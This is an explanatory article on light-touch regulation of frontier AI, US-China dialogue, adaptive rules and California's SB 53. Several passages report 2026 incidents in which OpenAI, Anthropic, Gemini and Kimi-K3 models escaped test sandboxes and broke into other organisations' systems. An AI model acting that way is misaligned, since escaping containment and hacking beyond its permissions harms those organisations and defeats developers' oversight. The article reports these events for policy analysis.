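# International dialogue and light-touch regulation as approaches to governing frontier AI

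## What are light-touch regulation and AI dialogue?

Light-touch regulation of artificial intelligence relies on existing law, voluntary commitments by companies and disclosure, and lets companies train or release models without government permission. International dialogue on AI is discussion between countries, rivals as well as allies, about the technology's dangers and how to address them. It ranges from scientific workshops to summits of national leaders. The two are often discussed together, partly because the same politicians and executives argue about both, but they are separate choices. A government can negotiate with China while requiring its own AI companies to get licenses, or it can do neither.

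Light-touch regulation and AI dialogue both concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer a medical question and plan a journey, whereas older systems each did one job. The American companies at the frontier include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because the most capable models keep changing, lawmakers who need a fixed definition often use a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

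### The harms in dispute

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. As summarised by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), these are malicious use (crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable behaviour and possible loss of control) and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. The debate over frontier AI is mostly about the first two. People fear that someone will use a model to make a weapon or break into a power grid, that a model will pursue aims its makers did not set and cannot stop, or that it will do serious damage by mistake.

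The second and third of those fears are hard to separate in practice. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) lists incidents from the summer of 2026. In July a group of OpenAI models escaped from their training environment, then hacked into OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations in the same month, and similar cases followed with Google's Gemini and with Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. No attacker directed these break-ins, so they were accidents, but they were also small-scale losses of control because the models got past limits their developers had set.

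### From existing law to a ban

Governments have a range of policies to choose from. From lightest to strictest:

- Existing law only: legislators pass nothing specific to AI, and prosecutors and courts apply the law on hacking, fraud or defective products once harm has happened.
- Voluntary commitments: a company promises in public to do something, such as test its models for help with biological weapons, and no law obliges it to keep the promise.
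- Mandatory disclosure: the law obliges a developer to publish its safety plans or report serious incidents, but leaves the content of the plans to the developer.
- Outside audit: an independent examiner checks whether the developer does what its plans promise.
- Tests before release: a developer must put a model through set tests, and satisfy the state or an approved tester, before anyone else gets to use it.
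- Licensing: a developer needs the state's permission to train or release a model at all, and the state can refuse it or take it away.
- A cap or ban: nobody may build beyond a stated limit, whatever safeguards they offer.

Light-touch regulation covers the first three. Strict rules, meaning legally binding duties that can stop or delay a model, begin with the tests. Audit can fall on either side. It is close to a licence if a bad result blocks the release, but amounts to disclosure checked by a second party if the only consequence is embarrassment for the company.

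The range orders policies by legal force, not by how demanding they are. Several AI companies have made if-then commitments, which are promises to adopt a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a model shows a stated dangerous capability. A promise to stop is very demanding, but it is still light-touch as long as the company can drop it without breaking any law. A policy's legal force can also change over time. Under adaptive governance, legislators design rules to be revised, tightened or dropped as evidence arrives, through a procedure fixed in advance. Such rules can start anywhere in the range. IISD notes that in a small number of jurisdictions, practices for managing AI risk are beginning to turn into legal requirements. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

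Some policies do not fit a single category on the list. Under an executive order that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, the US government asks developers to submit "covered frontier models" for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* (2026). Companies may decline, so this is formally a voluntary commitment, but Welch calls the mechanism strident and only nominally voluntary. If developers feel unable to decline, the order works more like a test before release, without the published criteria or right of appeal that a statute might provide.

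The stricter measures on the list were still mostly proposals in Washington that autumn. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would introduce a joint bill before the November elections. The most drastic proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont. He and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, according to Curi (2026) in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*.

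Since September 2026 the White House has also used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. According to the White House, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on that usage. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence in the narrower sense, and nobody in this debate proposes to ban AI in general.

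### Dialogue, soft law and treaties

Official dialogue, which diplomats call track 1, is talk between governments. For example, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Bessent said the American side had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security, and that China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, instead describes the same talks as a resumption after a two-year halt. Officials can commit their governments, but their talks depend on the state of the wider relationship.

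Unofficial dialogue, or track 2, brings together scientists, former officials or other private persons, often with governments informed. Participants can speak more freely because they cannot commit anyone to anything, and they can keep meeting when diplomats do not. They usually produce a shared text about the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, sets out the research its contributors think the field needs, including secure facilities for testing models and ways to assess the risk of losing control of a system. Singapore's government has backed the project from the start, which shows that the difference between official and unofficial dialogue can be small.

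Even without an agreement, either kind of talk can give each side information about the other. By Thorbecke's modest standard, talks succeed if each side learns enough about what the other fears, and what it is doing about it, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. Thorbecke adds that the talks need to be kept separate from the trade dispute, because a government that treats catastrophic risk as a bargaining chip will eventually trade it away. As an example of Chinese suspicion, Thorbecke cites a warning on Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology.

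When talks do produce a text, it is usually soft law, meaning declarations, standards and promises that guide conduct without legal force. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, adopted at the first AI safety summit in November 2023 by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. Companies' voluntary commitments are also soft law. A norm is looser still. It is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct, whether or not a law states it. For example, most governments would presumably accept that nobody should use AI to make biological weapons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council in September that countries first agree on bans of that kind before building ways to check on one another.

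A treaty binds the states that join it under international law, and if one of them commits a serious breach, the others may suspend their own obligations. A declaration can contain nearly the same text, but its signatories don't intend to take on any legal duty. No legislature has to approve it, so a government can sign within days, and its successor can abandon it without breaking the law. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. That would be difficult to get for any agreement with China, which is one reason negotiators often settle for a declaration.

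A binding agreement does not guarantee compliance, however. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a treaty, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. This is why people pay attention to verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* (2026), 17 senators asked for a formal agreement with China and "technological verification" of whatever the two sides agreed. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, goes further and argues for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In this view, the two countries do not need to trust each other if each is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

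### Where the two subjects meet, and where they part

Competition with China is one link between light-touch regulation and AI dialogue. Opponents of domestic rules often say that rules would slow American companies and leave Chinese ones free. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that if Congress were to "hyper-regulate" AI, "we'll lose the race to China". If the problem with rules is that China would not follow them, an understanding with China would reduce the disadvantage of adopting them. People who worry about the race therefore have a reason to want talks, though those who make this argument do not always draw that conclusion.

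Dialogue also resembles light-touch regulation. It is the option for international governance that commits the parties to least, roughly as existing law and voluntary promises are for domestic regulation. It therefore attracts people who want nothing stronger, as well as people who want something much stronger and see no other way to begin.

These links are loose enough that prominent people hold each of the four combinations of views. In October 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called for more dialogue with China in an interview with the American broadcaster CNBC. He had by then become a leading opponent of the tighter regulation that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic want, according to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋：英伟达在AI安全上“绝对必须”与中国公司合作* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. The table compares Huang with Trump, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

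| | For talks or agreements with China | Against working with China |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules at home | Jensen Huang: Nvidia must work with Chinese AI companies on safety, and the United States should step up dialogue (October 2026, paraphrased from 凤凰网) | Donald Trump: "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", the Department of Justice (Roytburg); "We're leading now over China and everyone else" (KSL) (September 2026) |
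| Strict rules at home | Bernie Sanders: regulating AI is "as American as apple pie"; Trump should negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI (September 2026, Curi) | Steve Bannon: "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party, then regulate at home (September 2026, Curi) |

Sanders and Bannon spoke on the same day at an event organised by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. They agreed that the companies have too much power but disagreed almost completely about China. This is fair evidence that a person's view on the companies' power does not determine their view on China.

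None of the four fits perfectly. Huang is less strict about keeping rules light than the table suggests. On the All-In podcast in September, Huang dismissed a 10% risk of extinction as an invention but backed outside assessment of AI companies, modelled on financial audits. 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026) summarises the conversation in Chinese. Huang also has a commercial interest in both halves of the position, since Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and would like to sell more of them in China.

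Trump has opposed governing AI jointly with China more in his statements than in his actions. On September 29, he said that governing AI with Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products. Days earlier, his government had agreed with China to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents.

Supporters of talks want very different things from them. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think that neither country is ready to slow down but that the two still have plenty to discuss. Sanders wants a pause, which Gewirtz and Sheehan think isn't achievable for now. In Robles and DiMolfetta (2026), *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, argues for talks from self-interest, saying that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents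 hacking their systems" any more than Americans do.

Bannon is the hardest to place. The remarks that Curi quotes are about chips and technology ("No chips, no black marketed chips"), so they are a demand for export controls, the government limits on selling or renting out advanced chips abroad. Bannon did not say that diplomats should refuse to meet. A government can withhold chips from a rival and still talk to it about accidents, and some observers expected Washington to do both. When Huang resigned from Nvidia in November over affairs, including one with an alleged Chinese spy, MacCarthy (2026) predicted in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that American officials would tighten the chip controls and that the AI safety talks with China would go ahead regardless.

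## Why might governments regulate frontier AI lightly?

Competition with China is one reason to regulate lightly, but an older case would apply even if no other country were building frontier AI. Its supporters argue that officials know too little to write good rules, that early rules target the wrong things and then stay in force, and that rules prevent benefits without anyone noticing the loss. They also argue that large companies shape rules to their own advantage, and that governments can protect people by regulating how AI is used instead of how it is built. Much of this reasoning comes from earlier disputes over the internet, medical devices and nuclear power.

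### Limited knowledge

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. A technology's effects depend on how people use it, so nobody can observe them until companies have sold products and customers rely on those products. By then both groups will resist new limits. A legislator writing rules for language models in 2020, for example, would have had to guess that by 2026 such models would be breaking into other companies' computers during tests.

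Supporters of light rules stress the early half of the dilemma, when governments do not yet know what to control. *Regulatory Humility in Practice* (Ohlhausen, 2015) uses the work of the economist Friedrich Hayek to explain why they don't. Maureen Ohlhausen was then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. She argued that knowledge about an industry is scattered among the people who work in it and slow to collect. Much of it is practical skill that they cannot put into words, and whatever the regulator does collect soon goes out of date. Because more detailed rules require more knowledge, Ohlhausen preferred to bring cases one at a time after harm had occurred. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst and long-standing advocate of light technology regulation, applied Hayek's ideas to AI in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI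 Safety* (2026).

Other people stress the second half of the dilemma and reach the opposite conclusion, that governments should act while they still can because control only gets harder. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, found this reasoning throughout academic writing on technology and society. Thierer objected that advocates of early control rarely provide a detailed plan, and that societies usually "muddle through" by adapting.

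Collingridge's own answer, according to Genus and Stirling (2018) in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, was that societies should prefer decisions they can easily correct, and keep several technical options open so that they don't depend on any one. Collingridge also listed signs that a technology will be hard to correct, including long lead times, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI shows most of these signs, since it needs enormous data centres full of specialised chips. That gives governments some reason to act before companies have finished building this infrastructure, though it doesn't favour any particular policy.

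The best reply to the argument from ignorance is that governments have often controlled new technologies in time. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, describes three kinds of success:

- Some new technologies cause harm in familiar ways. A factory may use a novel process, but regulators already understand the pollutants that come out of it.
- In nuclear power and civil aviation, engineers could not calculate every path to disaster, so they built in several layers of protection.
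- In the 1970s, when biologists first combined DNA from different organisms, some experts feared a catastrophe. Researchers paused while others assessed the danger, then continued under tighter laboratory rules.

Parson admits that the biologists may have been lucky, and puts AI among the technologies that are harder to regulate because they are so loosely defined that a law can easily cover too much or too little. Since 2016, frontier AI has come to resemble the DNA research in that a few organisations do most of the work. But private money pays for it, so governments cannot attach safety conditions to research grants the way they can with biologists.

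Parson thinks that where waiting to learn more could bring serious harm, governments should adopt controls despite uncertainty and be ready to tighten, loosen or redirect them.

### Rules with the wrong target

Even when lawmakers are right that a technology is dangerous, they may regulate the wrong feature of it. Parson cites legislation against cloning and stem-cell research, which drew its boundaries so clumsily that scientists could easily work around them. Ohlhausen cites another US agency, the Federal Communications Commission, which decided to apply rules from the era of the telephone monopoly to broadband internet.

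AI rules based on compute thresholds may cover the wrong models. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which, as Lawfare noted, was more than anyone had used for a model at the time. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of that. Both thresholds use computation as a proxy for dangerous abilities, which are much harder to measure. If developers learn to produce the same abilities with less computation, a dangerous model can fall below the threshold while a large but harmless one stays above it. The gap between the two thresholds also suggests that neither the US nor the EU knew how much computation it takes to make a model dangerous.

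A badly aimed rule does more damage if it is hard to remove. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, give the example of encryption, software that scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. The US government once restricted its export, proposed that every product include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action were both needed to undo the restrictions. Encryption then became the basis of online banking and shopping.

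However, how hard a rule is to repeal depends mostly on its legal form. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A statute lasts longer, but legislators can include an expiry date or a mandatory review.

The absence of rules, like rules themselves, can become hard to reverse. Parson points out that a technology attracts economic and political interests committed to its expansion, and that regulators then have to catch up with products already in wide use. If a government declines to regulate AI agents this year, it will face more companies with more to lose when it reconsiders.

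### Benefits that nobody sees

Ohlhausen borrowed another argument from the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who wrote in 1850 that a bad economist counts only the visible effects of a policy. Someone injured by a product can complain, but when a rule keeps a useful product off the market, the people it would have helped usually never find out, so nobody complains on their behalf. Regulators who respond to complaints will therefore tend to be too strict.

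Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, built a general policy on this idea. Under permissionless innovation, people may try out new technologies and business models by default, and society deals with problems as they appear. Anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance has to show why. Thierer contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which developers must first prove that an invention will do no harm. Thierer argues that this standard makes progress impossible, because nobody can prove that, and prolongs the dangers a new technology would have reduced. One of the book's examples of lost benefits is the US Food and Drug Administration's 2013 order that 23andMe stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test.

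Thierer accepts that precaution may make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He notes that governments already restrict uranium and bazookas. The main dispute is whether frontier AI belongs in the same category. An engineered epidemic would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but people disagree about how much AI raises the chance of one, and how soon, so two people could accept Thierer's test and still disagree about licensing. Supporters of strict rules often reject the requirement that a harm be highly probable, because they think even a small chance of an irreversible disaster justifies precaution.

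The best reply to Bastiat's point is that people can also overlook the harms of innovation. Parson observes that an innovation's benefits are usually expected, immediate and concrete, and go to particular people, whereas its harms are often unexpected, delayed and spread across the public. Companies may also have little reason to look for these harms. Kolt (2024), in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that AI developers underinvest in safety, partly because they are racing each other and partly because they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the damage.

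Parson's figures on nuclear power support arguments for both light regulation and precaution. Coal-fired electricity caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster killed about 35 people soon afterward, and researchers project about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. A country that gave up nuclear power out of fear and burned coal instead would probably lose more lives than it saved, which is the kind of unseen harm Thierer has in mind. But nuclear power became this safe under strict controls, with redundant equipment and procedures at every plant, so heavy precaution can be compatible with large benefits.

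Thierer cites Europe as evidence on a larger scale, testifying to the US House of Representatives in May 2025 that it "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation". Europe's technology companies have fallen behind American ones, but they also have less venture capital and a market divided by language, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from regulation.

There is also a democratic objection. *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson, 2015) treats permissionless innovation as an obstacle to public control of technology. If companies need no permission, other people get a say only after the product has reached them, when Collingridge would expect their influence to be weakest.

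### Rules that suit the largest companies

Regulation can protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for large and small companies, because both need lawyers, test reports and someone to answer the regulator. If those cost $5 million a year, they take up 5% of revenue for a company with sales of $100 million, but only 0.01% for one with sales of $50 billion. The larger company might welcome the rule, since it hurts smaller rivals more. It can also afford to send experts to every consultation and so influence what the rule says, which economists call regulatory capture.

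Thierer (2016) argues that established companies often exploit fears about new technologies to protect older ones, and quotes the congressman Jim Cooper: "The future has no lobbyists." Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) makes a similar accusation about AI in its title. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for tighter regulation, but executives would do so whether they hoped to block competitors or feared their own products, so it is hard to infer their motives from the request alone.

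The content of a proposed rule is better evidence. A law that applies only above a high compute threshold falls mainly on the largest developers and costs most start-ups nothing, so it is a poor way to drive them out of business. It could still hinder a well-funded newcomer trying to reach the frontier, or a group that gives its models away and has no revenue to cover the cost. The strength of the capture argument for frontier AI therefore depends on details such as who is exempt and how much the tests cost.

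Companies can also use their influence to keep rules weak. Genus and Stirling cite Robert Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. His laboratory received money from companies that made leaded petrol. Voluntary commitments give industry even more influence, because companies write the promises they have to keep. People who worry about industry capturing regulators therefore have reason to want independent experts in government, and having no rules at all may not reassure them.

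### Protection at the point of use

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the most developed recent case for regulating frontier developers lightly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expected AI to change society slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because businesses and institutions take time to reorganise around a new tool. They wanted governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to make resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, their main defence against catastrophe. They warned that drastic measures to keep control of superintelligent AI could make things worse. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan wrote that AI's transformative effects would come "over decades" and judged that preparation for catastrophic risks was "on track".

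Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their 2026 essay that slow adoption offers little protection against criminals, because an attacker does not have to wait for a large organisation to change how it works. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Governments have been able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI does not depend on any similarly scarce material. Kapoor and Narayanan say that rivals can match the best models within months, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the frontier. Restrictions on release therefore delay the spread of a new ability by a few months. To delay it longer, governments would have to license models and suppress open ones.

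Better defences, by contrast, work whichever model an attacker uses. When internet worms began to cause billions of dollars of damage, companies improved browsers and operating systems, installed fixes faster and paid people who reported flaws. Automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years. Anyone can download them, but defenders have benefited because they know their own systems best. Against biological attack, Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, neither of which requires control over AI developers.

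One reply is that protecting people where they use AI comes too late if the harm happens before anyone uses it. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the models in the break-ins of summer 2026 were still in research and testing. They had not reached the public, so there were no customers to regulate. This is a strong objection to rules that cover only the users of AI, but a weaker one to resilience, because a company with better defences is safer from both escaped models and human hackers. Still, the developer was best placed to prevent the escape.

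Another reply is that governments can regulate both frontier models and the sectors that use them. Lawfare compares AI with aviation, where the US regulator approves each new aircraft and other rules cover pilots, maintenance and where planes may land. Some supporters of sector rules take a similar view. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Howell (2026) says managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing it in frontier models. That position leaves room for regulating both.

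Critics have also questioned how far the "normal technology" idea applies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies, although its author thinks the idea's policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that the "normal technology" argument does not extend to laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

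The most serious difficulty, which Kapoor and Narayanan raise themselves, is that resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, and the US government is bad at both. They call its record so far "underwhelming". A government could cite resilience as a reason to leave developers alone, then fail to pay for it, and end up with neither regulation nor resilience.

By November 2026 their position had moved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think people and organisations will set the pace of social change. But they now say institutions need serious reform, and they criticise those who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer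 than human drivers. They describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. This is a gloomier judgement than "on track", and acting on it would require a great deal of government work, even if little of it would involve telling developers what they may build.

### Humility and deregulation

Ohlhausen called the right attitude "regulatory humility", which means recognising the limits of regulation and acting within them. Humility about how much officials know is not enough to justify deregulation, which means removing rules or declining to make them. A person also has to believe that mistakes made by regulating are worse, or harder to correct, than mistakes made by waiting.

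Ohlhausen's statements show how easily studying a technology before regulating it can merge with waiting for it to cause harm. In a 2013 speech for the FTC, Ohlhausen said that officials should study a new technology, identify its likely harms and check whether existing law could deal with them before assuming that they needed new rules. That approach still allows new rules if existing law falls short. By 2017, as acting head of the agency, Ohlhausen was saying it would wait for the risks of internet-connected devices to "materialize", according to Gizmodo's *Trump’s Acting FTC Chair Thinks Our Next Big Internet Disaster Might Solve Itself*. Waiting is reasonable if a court can repair the damage afterwards, as it often can when a company has deceived its customers, but much less reasonable if no court could.

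Other writers start from the same uncertainty and ask governments to do more. Genus and Stirling describe the legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff's "technologies of humility" as methods that bring citizens into decisions about a technology early. *Radical Optionality* accepts that uncertainty makes delay tempting but argues that delay has its own risks. LawAI, a research institute, starts from "profound uncertainty" about what transformative AI will be able to do and concludes that governments should keep their options open.

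Humility can even count against some light-touch policies. According to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, Thierer urged Congress in September 2025 to preempt state rules on frontier models, meaning that federal law would override them. Yet if nobody knows which rules work, letting states try different ones is a way to find out, and resembles the trial and error that Thierer recommends for companies. The usual answer, which is a fair practical point but has little to do with humility, is that a developer cannot easily build a separate model for each state, so the strictest state ends up making policy for the whole country.

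The table sets out what would have to be true for each argument to justify having no rules specific to frontier AI, and which policy it supports otherwise.

| Argument | Justifies no rules only if | Otherwise supports |
|---|---|---|
| Limited knowledge | Mistakes from waiting are cheaper to fix than mistakes from regulating | Disclosure, and rules that officials can revise |
| Wrong target | Legislators cannot repeal or amend a bad rule | Expiry dates, and rules about results instead of methods |
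| Unseen benefits | The lost benefits outweigh the harm prevented, even for the mildest useful rule | A comparison of costs and benefits for each rule |
| Capture | Large companies would control any rule | Exemptions for small companies, and independent experts |
| Protection at the point of use | Defences are ready before dangerous abilities spread, and developers cause no harm during testing | Public spending on resilience, alongside rules for developers |

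The arguments from unseen benefits and capture come closest to supporting no rules, because the ability to revise a rule later does not fully answer either. If a government delays a useful model for two years and then drops the rule, patients or customers have still gone two years without the model. Frequent revision also gives lobbyists more chances to change the text. Both arguments are much weaker against easily met requirements, such as publishing a safety plan, which delay nothing and leave little for a large company to exploit. The other three arguments are mostly reasons to regulate carefully and prepare for mistakes.

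Some advocates of light regulation now see dangers in having no law. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reports that Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticised the government's growing intervention after the takedown of an Anthropic model in June 2026. Without a statute, companies can cite few settled rules when officials pressure them. In November, Londono urged Congress to pass a light-touch law in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute. Londono saw a chance for a compromise that dealt with the main concerns, because many members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation but the president could veto it.

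## How do adaptive rules work?

Legislators can amend any law, but when they write an adaptive rule, they decide in advance what triggers it, what it then requires, what officials should learn from it, who must review the results, and how the rule can then tighten, loosen or expire.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has all of these parts. It applied to a list of chemicals and required rich countries to halve their production of CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Each country reported its production every year. Panels of scientists and engineers had to assess the evidence at least every four years, and the member governments could then vote to speed up the cuts without asking national parliaments to approve a new treaty. In 1990 they voted to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by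 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

The parts of an adaptive rule depend on one another. Reviewers can weigh only the information they receive, which is limited to the products and events the rule covers. If legislators choose a poor trigger, there may be no information for the later steps, which is roughly what happened in California in 2026.

### Tools for revision

A review clause requires someone to examine a rule by a set date. Under a sunset clause, the rule lapses on that date unless legislators renew it. Sunset clauses stop a bad rule from surviving through neglect, but they also let opponents end a good one by blocking its renewal. In 1994 Congress passed a ten-year federal ban on assault weapons, which lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Renewal can also become a formality. In 2001 Congress set 16 new surveillance powers to expire at the end of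 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

Legislators can instead write the aim into law and leave the details to an expert body, which sets the number or the test and updates it as the technology changes. Updating a rule this way is faster than passing a new law, but voters have less control over the people who decide. The Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) summarises a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission of seven appointed experts. Companies would submit safety plans to the commission and notify it before expanding their systems' capabilities.

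Under an if-then commitment, what a developer must do depends on test results. A developer might promise that if a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, nobody outside the company will get access until independent testers have tried and failed to extract that help. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the promise, because the developer has to do little before then.

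The record of these promises is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model after concluding that the model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. That looks like a commitment working as intended. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an index in which the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. Companies that set both the conditions and the responses themselves can change them when they become hard to keep.

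In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product on a limited number of real customers for a limited time, while the regulator watches and relaxes some of the usual rules. The regulator learns how the product behaves before writing permanent rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial companies in 2016. Sandboxes suit an AI tool for lenders or hospitals better than a frontier model with dangerous abilities, because capping the number of customers does little to limit the damage if the model breaks into other companies' computers. (The word "sandbox" also means a sealed computing environment for testing software, which is what OpenAI's models escaped from.)

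The most ambitious design is the regulatory market, which Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company must hire one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, which they can update without waiting for a legislature. The government checks their results and can withdraw their licences.

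In a regulatory market, companies could hire the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings, and the agencies rated many of those securities far too highly. Government officials therefore need to be able to recognise when a regulator tests models badly, even though they no longer need to know how to test the models themselves.

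California has adopted a much weaker version. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a 2026 law, SB 813, that creates a class of state-approved auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. The approval criteria are due by May 1, 2027. A developer that hires an approved auditor may cite the audit in a later lawsuit over harm, and the court will treat it as relevant but not conclusive. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors starting in 2029.

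### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the most prominent American attempt at an adaptive rule for frontier AI. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to the news site Mission Local, that bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report recommended transparency, reporting of harmful events and thresholds that adapt over time, according to the National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025).

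The report called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains that this approach eases the dilemma between regulating too early and too late because the law produces evidence. The government trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence so that officials can check it.

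A July 2025 draft of California's AI safety bill required outside audits, but the final law does not. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill's approach "light-touch" and noted that the bill set no particular standard for a company's safety plan.

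The law covers any developer that trains, or begins to train, a "frontier model", which is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The main duties, from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), are as follows.

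| Duty | Who has it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
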